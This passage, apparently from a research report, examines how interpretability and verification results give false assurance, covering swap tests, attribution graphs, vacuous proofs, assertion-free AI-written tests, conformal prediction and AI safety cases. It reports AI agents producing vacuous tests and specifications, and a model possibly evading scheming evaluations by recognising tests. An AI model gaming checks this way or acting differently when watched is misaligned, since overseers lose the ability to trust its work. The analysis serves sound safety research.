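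Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

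Swap tests still have some value despite these results, because a perfect score rules out every algorithm and location that would have scored lower. But it does not distinguish among the thousands that remain. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable.

### Restricting the map

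The most direct reply to the theorem is to restrict φ before the search begins. A rotation cannot encode an arbitrary lookup table, and rotations often fail to fit, so a good fit with one is some evidence for the proposed mechanism. But the restriction has to suit the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate. A search restricted to rotations would miss variables stored this way.

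Rotations can also fit a mechanism that does not exist. Suppose a network keeps a number g for the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and never uses it. Another number, n, determines the verb, which is "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. The activation (g, n) is (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with two new entries:

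(g + n)/√2 and (n − g)/√2

Moving the first entry from "the woman" to "the man" and rotating back gives g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the network now writes "the man are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the rotation connected an unused value to one the network uses.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this kind of false mechanism in real language models. Using rotations followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions, they made the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. They also fit the carry variable to Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier researchers had failed to do with rotations alone. The carry result is more troubling because people are more likely to believe it.

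Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found for the carry lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. If the model had relied on those two dimensions to carry, accuracy should have fallen much further, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Restricting the map makes the theorem apply to fewer cases, but a good fit still needs further evidence.

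### Penalising complexity

Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize complicated ones. Every algorithm would still fit, and nobody has a principled way to decide how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same dispute over probes was never resolved.

Comparisons help a little. If a simple map fits a trained network much better than it fits a random network, training has probably changed something relevant. Earlier researchers also applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alignment maps to measure how well a map can fit an arbitrary rule. Like restriction, these methods limit where the theorem applies but don't remove the problem.

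### Testing a finished map on new cases

The theorem's perfect map is built with full knowledge of every input and every required answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map found from a limited sample will work on inputs the search never saw, so a test on new inputs can fail. Such a test addresses the problem the theorem raises, as long as the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. The high scores on random networks were measured on held-out examples, but those examples resembled the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low.

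Testing on new inputs does not catch every false mechanism. The gender-to-verb map also worked on held-out sentences, because the unused gender signal and the verb signal are present in those too. The model's normal behaviour shows that this map is false, since the model does not write "the woman are". The carry map can't be ruled out this way, so the deletion test was needed.

### Accepting several explanations

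Some researchers see no need for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If several explanations of a network predict its behaviour and let people control it, each may be good enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues keep a permissive definition, because even a strange map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such map explains the network, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new situations. For example, if a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes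 and faces are alike in the same way, the claim that the child uses a general notion of sameness predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows. A map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions.

This reply accepts the theorem and changes the claim from "the network runs this algorithm" to "this algorithm predicts what the network will do". The new claim is testable and may be all an engineer needs. It is riskier for an auditor worried about rare situations, because explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input can give different ones on the next.

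In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They tried their method on 600 networks built from six known algorithms, so they could check its answers. Networks that sorted a list scored 0.43 on average for similarity to one another and 0.01 for similarity to networks that counted the list's items.

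### A match guaranteed by error terms

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, need no search to match the network's output. Each graph shows how features inside a language model seem to lead from a prompt to the next word. To draw it, researchers replace some of the model's layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates those layers using a few readable features. The imitation is imperfect, so they add an error term:

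transcoder's output + (original output − transcoder's output) = original output

The resulting "local replacement model" behaves exactly like the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only on the prompt for which the errors were computed. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder were random or always returned zero, so it is no evidence that the features describe the model's computation.

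The size of the error terms depends on the transcoder. Researchers commonly report two scores. Completeness is the share of the influence on each node of the graph that doesn't come from error terms, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence that travels from prompt to output without passing through any error term. For the transcoders compared in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), completeness was about 0.89 to 0.90 and replacement about 0.58 to 0.62. The two can differ this much because the replacement score compounds the errors across steps. For example, if 10% of the influence came from errors at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, would avoid them all.

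*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how the error terms can hide a failure. The researchers edited one fact in a model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06, while neither changed much on prompts about other facts. The output still matched the edited model's exactly, because the error terms supplied what the transcoder could no longer reproduce.

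Small errors also do not show that a graph is a useful simplification. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph using all the original neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because no error remains. Such a graph simplifies nothing, so scores are comparable only between graphs with similar numbers of active features.

Interventions, such as swapping "Texas" for California in Claude Haiku 3.5, provide more direct evidence. Distributed alignment search trains its map to make swaps succeed, but a transcoder is trained only to imitate layers. The transcoder's features are already fixed when researchers make the swap, so the swap can fail to have the predicted effect.

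## Formal and statistical guarantees that say little

An attribution graph reproduces the original model's output because of how researchers define its error terms. Engineers also rely on guarantees that are much harder to establish, such as a proof that a program meets its specification or a theorem about how often a prediction is right. Even a true guarantee of this kind gives no reason to trust a system if a useless system could have it too.

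### Specifications that pass because nothing happens

Model checking is a way to prove that a hardware or software design has a given property. A program called a model checker explores every state the design can reach. It either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

Suppose a circuit controls access to a memory that several processors share, and its designers want to prove that every request is eventually granted. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this becomes

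always (request → eventually grant)

The arrow means "if … then". Suppose a wiring mistake stops all requests from reaching the circuit. No request arrives, so none can go ungranted. The specification is therefore vacuously true, and the model checker reports success. It would still report success if the designers had also left out the part that issues grants.

In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an automatic way to detect this. Their method alters the specification and runs the model checker again on the same design. Here it would replace "grant" with "false", a statement that never holds:

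always (request → eventually false)

A design can satisfy this version only if no request ever occurs, so a design that passes satisfied the original specification vacuously. If the design fails, the model checker produces a run containing a request, which the designers can inspect to see how the design satisfies the original specification in that case.

Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the surrounding hardware. Both observations come from one laboratory, but they show that the problem was common among experts working on real products.

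Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method in 1999 to a richer logic and to every part of a specification. To find out whether a part matters, one could try replacing it with every possible statement. They proved that one replacement is enough for each place where a part occurs, either "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy. For "request" it is "true":

always (true → eventually grant)

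This version requires grants to keep coming whether or not any processor requests one. A circuit that repeatedly gives each processor a turn satisfies it, so the method reports that requests did not affect the original result.

However, taking turns may be what the designers wanted. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that later studies found engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, by Ben-David and Kupferman, proposes ranking the results because users find some highly informative and others meaningless. The method also does not check requirements that nobody wrote down, so a circuit that grants the memory to two processors at once can satisfy the request specification without any vacuity.

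### Tests without assertions

Developers test most software instead of proving it correct. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input, and an assertion in the test compares the result with an expected value. Code coverage is the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. This Python function sets the price of a museum ticket:

```
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 18:
        return 10
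    else:
        return 20
```

A test that calls the function with ages 10 and 40 runs both branches, so coverage is 100%. If the test contains no assertion, it passes no matter what prices the function returns and can fail only if the program crashes.

Mutation testing checks whether tests would detect a fault. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) says a set of tests kills a mutant if the set passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original.

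Five possible mutants of the ticket function change `<` to `<=`, `<` to `>`, 18 to 19, 10 to 11, and 20 to 21.

| Test | Coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 10 and 40, no assertions | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Ages 10 and 40, asserting prices of 10 and 20 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The same, plus an assertion that age 18 costs 20 | 100% | 5 of 5 |

Without the assertion about age 18, the tests miss the two mutants that change the price only for 18-year-olds. Real tests can have an equally wide gap between coverage and mutation score. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes AI-written tests that reached 100% line and branch coverage of one program but had a mutation score of 4%.

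*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) looked for assertions in 86,156 sets of changes that five AI coding agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the added code had no explicit check or only a weak one, such as checking that a result exists. Many of these were edits to files that may already have contained good assertions. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

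That study did not include tests written by people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared contributions within the same Java projects and found that the odds of a new test containing an assertion were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. Tests without assertions are therefore not unique to AI.

Good assertions also need suitable inputs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, found that AI-written tests had strong assertions on average but often left out unusual inputs. The tests included a missing value in only 34.8% of relevant cases, and a negative number in 23.8%.

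### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

Even a perfect mutation score does not show that the code is right. Suppose the museum charges 18-year-olds the child's price, so the function should have used `<=`. The tests in the last row of the table still pass and kill every mutant, including the one that uses `<=`, which is the correct program.

A language model that writes tests by reading the code can easily make this mistake. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. A faulty version treats "abc" as different from the same letters stored in another format. A model wrote a test that required the wrong answer when it saw the faulty version, and one that required the right answer when it saw the corrected version.

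Zhao and colleagues used 318 functions with known bugs to study when coverage indicates how well tests detect bugs. When the tests were written from correct code, models with higher average branch coverage also tended to detect more of the bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across models), but when they were written from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests exposed the bug. High coverage can therefore be a reason to expect a model's tests to catch future mistakes, but it is little reason to think they have caught existing ones.

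Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests pass only because the code is faulty. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three open-source projects and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

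Existing tools would have discarded those revealing tests because they keep a generated test only if it passes on the current code. Every accepted test therefore passes at first, whether the code is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of those passes is 1. A test can become informative later, when a change to the code makes it fail. But if that change corrects a fault, the failing test will look like a reason to undo the correction. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of the fault-protecting tests were still protecting their faults at the end of the period they studied. The faults were artificial, so these rates may differ for mistakes programmers make.

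### Proofs of a weak specification

A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. In programming languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer writes a precondition, which defines the inputs the code accepts, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. A verifier then tries to prove that the result meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition.

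*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, the verifier will accept a program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

A program may also have no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. On a standard coding benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The verifier had still proved other properties of those programs, such as that they eventually stop. The method's example prompt did not include a postcondition either, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting acceptance as a measure of quality, not the method.

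The team's own system rejects any program whose postconditions never refer to a separately written specification. Every program it verifies therefore passes that check by construction, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests.

When a system does write specifications, weak ones are much more common than trivial ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-generated programs that the Verus verifier had accepted. Only 104 had a trivial specification, meaning a precondition that no input can meet or a postcondition that every result meets. However, just 42.3% of the programs passed all the checks, which also included sample inputs and outputs and a comparison with a reference specification. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its postcondition fixed the length of the result but did not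 require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

*Re:Form* (2025) found a similar pattern in 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny. Sixty had specifications that were too weak, and four had trivial ones.

Acceptance by the verifier was still some evidence of a good specification. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that, among programs that reached the proof stage, the verifier accepted about 93% of those whose specifications were provably equivalent to the reference and 71% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because a failed proof of equivalence does not show that two specifications differ. The team also looked closely at 61 reference specifications that seemed suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective.

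Experts also write weak specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. A later version could have lost that property and still passed verification. *DafnyCert* finds such gaps by mutating a program and keeping the mutants that still verify. If a mutant's output differs from the original's on a permitted input, the specification does not determine which output is right.

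Proof checkers for mathematics have the same limitation. They certify that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses, and anything follows from hypotheses that contradict one another. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports finding contradictory hypotheses in a formal version of a statement from a mathematical handbook. A translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful to the original, but a review of the proof revealed the contradiction. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works, much as Beer and colleagues replaced "grant" with "false". This check catches contradictory hypotheses, but a theorem that passes may still not be the intended one.

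### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Some statistical guarantees hold however bad the underlying model is. Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, turns any classifier into one that returns a set of possible labels. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label (this has nothing to do with code coverage). A developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and follows four steps:

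1. Choose a score s(x, y) for how badly label y fits input x, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, and calculate the score of each one's true label.
3. Sort these scores and set the threshold q to the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most q.

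The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the n examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The score of the new example's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The set contains the true label if that rank is k or lower. The probability of such a rank is k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise the probability. The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

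Suppose there are ten classes, 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, so that k is 90, and every label of every input gets a random score between 0 and 1 instead of a classifier's score. The 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.9 on average, so every label, right or wrong, has a 90% chance of being in the set. The true label is therefore included as often as the theorem guarantees, but the sets contain nine labels on average, and more than a third of them contain all ten.

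A classifier whose first choice is right 90% of the time could provide 90% coverage with one label per set. The size of the sets therefore distinguishes a good classifier from a random number generator, while 90% coverage does not.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 10% to another, coverage of 95% in the larger group and 45% in the smaller one gives 90% overall. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each group they can identify, if they have enough examples from it. But statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

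Random scores would give 90% coverage in both groups, because they do not depend on the patient. Equal coverage is worth having, but like overall coverage, it is not evidence of a good classifier.

If the hospital sets its threshold on last year's patients and measured coverage falls to 70% this year, the patients have probably changed or the software has a fault. A difference of a few points would be weak evidence, since with 99 examples chance alone typically shifts coverage by about 3 points. A drop in coverage can indicate these problems only because a real classifier's scores depend on its input; random scores would keep the same coverage however the patients changed.

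### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to give advanced AI systems much stronger guarantees than any set of tests could provide. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI will meet the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit.

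Much depends on the last condition. If a certain kind of harm cannot occur in the world model, or the specification does not mention it, a dangerous system can pass, just as the memory circuit passed when no requests could reach it. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but engineers think there is a 5% chance that the world model omits something important. They can then conclude only that the chance of harm is at most about 5%, and proving a bound a thousand times lower would hardly change that figure.

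In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal guarantees will apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, not to the world itself. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified aspects of it, but they had not proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

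Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for people. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA does, so nobody could write the world model such a proof would need.

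*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a coauthor of the proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but denies that the model must be exact. The model can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps much that could not. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, and the system is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof applies to the real system even though nobody has predicted the exact temperature.

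This answers the complaint that every model simplifies. Caution also makes the verifier's task harder, since a model that allows for more possibilities contains more ways for the system to fail, but a proof that succeeds anyway is worth more. The verifier still cannot establish that the temperature will stay below 50. Evidence for that has to come from physics, measurement or engineering experience, and for the DNA machine none of these is yet sufficient.

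The reply therefore adds a monitor that would compare the running system with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler, safer system if they diverged. Guarantees could also cover only short periods, after which the AI would need fresh approval. These measures would help with errors that show up in the monitored data while there is still time to act, but would help less with harms that nobody measures or that happen too quickly to reverse.

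In one of the reply's own examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no proven limit on its error.

The two sides disagree less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, and the reply argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly succeed. It points out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one requires people to write them down where others can inspect them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone can build sound world models for the situations that matter most. The reply predicts that AI tools will make this much easier, while Dickson doubts that strong guarantees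 against major AI threats will be possible in the near term.

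## How built-in properties come to be read as evidence

Integrated gradients produces attributions that sum to the correct total, and a conformal prediction set contains the true label as often as its theorem guarantees. These facts give false assurance when someone treats them as evidence for a different claim, such as that a model relies on sensible features. People tend to make this mistake gradually. The reception of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) shows several of the steps, because the technical paper, the company's announcement and the press coverage are all public.

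### When nobody can check the answer

Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description of it is accurate. The company therefore counts a description as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

Scoring NLAs by reconstruction error was sensible engineering, because training needs a number to optimize and a computer can calculate this one without human help. But a good score doesn't establish that an NLA's descriptions are accurate. Someone who later hears that an NLA scores well could easily assume that they are, although the developers adopted the score because they could not measure accuracy.

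Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, describe the same substitution in their own field, workplace safety research. Researchers began quantifying safety culture and leadership before anyone had properly described either. Some studies measured the quality of an organisation's safety management by asking its own safety staff, who might rate it highly whether or not it prevented accidents. Rae and colleagues would use a proxy only after someone had shown that it reliably tracks what it is meant to measure.

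Regulators can also adopt a poor proxy. The Tech Policy Press commentary *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* argues that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared medical devices because they resembled approved ones, not because they matched clinical reality. According to the commentary, governance frameworks that judge AI systems by the consistency of their outputs make the same mistake.

### Technical words with everyday meanings

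The names of these properties make it easy to forget that they differ from the qualities they stand in for. An attribution is complete in the technical sense if its parts add up to the right total, but it can still leave out something important that a complete explanation, in the ordinary sense, would include. Explained variance measures how closely one set of numbers matches another, and it can be high even if nobody understands why they match.

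"Faithful" has two technical meanings. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation of an activation faithful if the activation plays the role the explanation describes. Researchers also call a transcoder faithful if its outputs match those of the layers it imitates. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside, so a transcoder can be faithful in the second sense while its readable features misdescribe the original model.

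Bilodeau and colleagues report that people commonly consider complete and linear attribution methods more reliable than simpler ones, and that developers often cite these proven properties to promote the methods. Researchers have used such methods for intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and predicting how chemicals bind. The word "complete" may have contributed to the methods' reputation for reliability, but the proofs and the popularity of the software could also explain it.

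Another loaded word is "explanation," which Anthropic's announcement applies to the verbalizer's output by definition: "We call this text an explanation." Šekrst and Geld object that the word suggests a connection to the truth that the text need not have.

### From the NLA paper to the headlines

According to Šekrst and Geld's summary, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede in the technical paper that false statements about the model's processing are harder to catch than false statements about the text it read. They also acknowledge that the verbalizer, as a full language model, can infer things that the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the description. The verbalizer could also achieve a good reconstruction simply by quoting the original text.

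The announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that the new method "does speak for itself—literally". In one safety test, the model did not say it suspected a test, but the caption says the NLA explanation "reveals its suspicions".

The announcement keeps the most important caveat, that NLA explanations can be wrong. It adds that errors about internal reasoning are harder to verify, and that the team looks for recurring themes and seeks independent confirmation. It also calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment. But it doesn't mention the warm start on Claude's summaries, or that the reconstruction objective does not require readable or meaningful text. A reader who knows only that activations are turned into text and back might suppose that the descriptions read like thoughts because training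 uncovered thoughts.

Press coverage went further. Šekrst and Geld cite the Japanese site GIGAZINE, which said NLAs convert AI models' thoughts into language, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which said they reveal the models' actual thoughts. Šekrst and Geld trace this wording to the announcement because the technical paper does not use it.

They worry that a regulator who has read such coverage will treat an NLA's text as testimony, or treat the absence of incriminating text as proof of innocence. This is a prediction, not a documented case. The second error would be more dangerous, because auditors with an NLA missed the planted objective at least 85% of the time in Anthropic's own test.

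### A zero in a clinical-trial study

Researchers who use a method sometimes draw the unsupported conclusion themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example from Liu and others, who studied how dropping an eligibility criterion, a rule for which patients may join a clinical trial, would affect the trial's hazard ratio. This ratio compares the rate of deaths among treated patients with the rate in a comparison group. Liu and others gave each criterion a Shapley value and concluded that the criteria with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

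A Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero because two large effects cancel out. Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B, with these invented results:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.10, and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.10, so A's Shapley value is 0. B's value is also 0, and the two values add up to the total change of 0. But dropping either criterion from a trial that uses both would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

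The study's conclusion may still have been right if its criteria hardly interacted. Bilodeau and colleagues quote it as an example of a common inference, not as a proven error. Recalculating the hazard ratio without the criterion would show directly whether the conclusion was right.

### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

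Eleven practitioners then explored the model. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can inspect directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. Only four noticed the problem with age. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

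In a survey of 197 practitioners, about half saw the real explanations, and the others saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. Participants' confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ significantly between the real and rearranged versions, so their approval was little evidence that an explanation was real. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model, again with no significant difference between the versions.

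Participants who saw the scrambling were less confident that the model itself was reasonable, and those with more experience of machine learning were also less willing to deploy it. Although all participants had access to a tutorial, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts represented, and about half did not understand them at all. Some expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which no interpretability tool could do at the time.

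### Whether explanations cause over-trust

Every participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey saw some kind of explanation, so the survey cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. Studies relevant to this question have produced conflicting results.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. It describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to the model even when its recommendation was wrong.

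Adding an explanation to an AI's advice does not always increase trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured whether people followed an AI's advice, rather than asking how much they trusted it. It tested counterfactual explanations, which say what would have changed the result, such as a higher income in a loan application. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. The effect of ranges disappeared when important features were hidden from participants.

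Relying more on an AI helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined 3,544 decisions in which the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. People switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so a switch was only weak evidence that the AI was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.4). Text and bar-chart explanations made people without AI experience more likely to accept correct answers (77% and 73% of the time, respectively), but made little difference to people with experience.

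People also misjudge quality even when they can compare answers side by side. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed participants two responses to the same query, one objectively better, and found that they did not always trust the better one more. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), users found SHAP explanations much harder to understand for cases near the model's decision boundary, where a small change to the input could reverse the prediction.

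Some kinds of explanation help people decide when to trust an AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants were most accurate, and least likely to trust wrong answers, when the explanation gave points both for and against the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. Both kinds probably helped because they gave people something to check, which fluency alone does not.

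### Probative blindness

In safety engineering, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for when safety activities "provide assurance of safety even where such assurance is unwarranted" (*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*). "Probative" means tending to prove something. They find probative blindness in accidents, with hindsight, and in everyday safety work, and they want organisations to examine how much their current activities prove.

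By this definition, even careful and honest people can create unwarranted assurance. An inspector who signs the form without inspecting creates it, but so does one who carefully carries out an inspection that could not have found the fault. The second case is harder to notice because a review of the inspector's work would find nothing wrong.

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 is a well-known example of unearned assurance. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not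 it was safe.

Routine audits can have the same weakness. On the forum of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand safety magazine, Bateman summarises research by Ben Hutchinson, who found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters. The audits did more to reassure people than to find serious problems.

Organisations may keep running audits that never find anything, partly because the audits have other uses. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that activities intended to manage safety are primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of their purpose.

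### Safety cases for AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the practice.

Aviation engineers develop an aircraft's safety case from the start of its design until it retires. They argue that the aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made while building it, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases focus on the moment of release and rely heavily on the developer's failure to find dangerous behaviour. This makes them vulnerable to probative blindness, where finding nothing is no evidence of safety because the tests would have found nothing in a dangerous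 model either.

Feakins and colleagues cite a risk-reduction argument from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who reported that a training method had cut scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. This result may not support a claim about real use, because a model that had merely learned to recognise the tests might show the same improvement.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", in which the document is written only to rubber-stamp a decision, but do not think researchers writing AI safety cases intend this.

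The widespread use of safety cases in other industries is also weak evidence that they work. An influential paper by Clymer and colleagues introduces safety cases to AI researchers by noting that six British industries use them. But Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, despite their use in almost every safety-critical industry. They also say that industries often adopt safety ideas before anyone has tested them. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) says the evidence is inconclusive because statistically meaningful data are hard to obtain and the effects of a safety case are hard to separate from those of the surrounding culture.

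Criticism of a safety case can be equally uninformative. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, observes that when an argument runs to hundreds of pages, believing its conclusion becomes close to a matter of faith. It adds that critics can almost always find holes in such an argument, though some of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. If nearly every long safety case has holes, finding some is only weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

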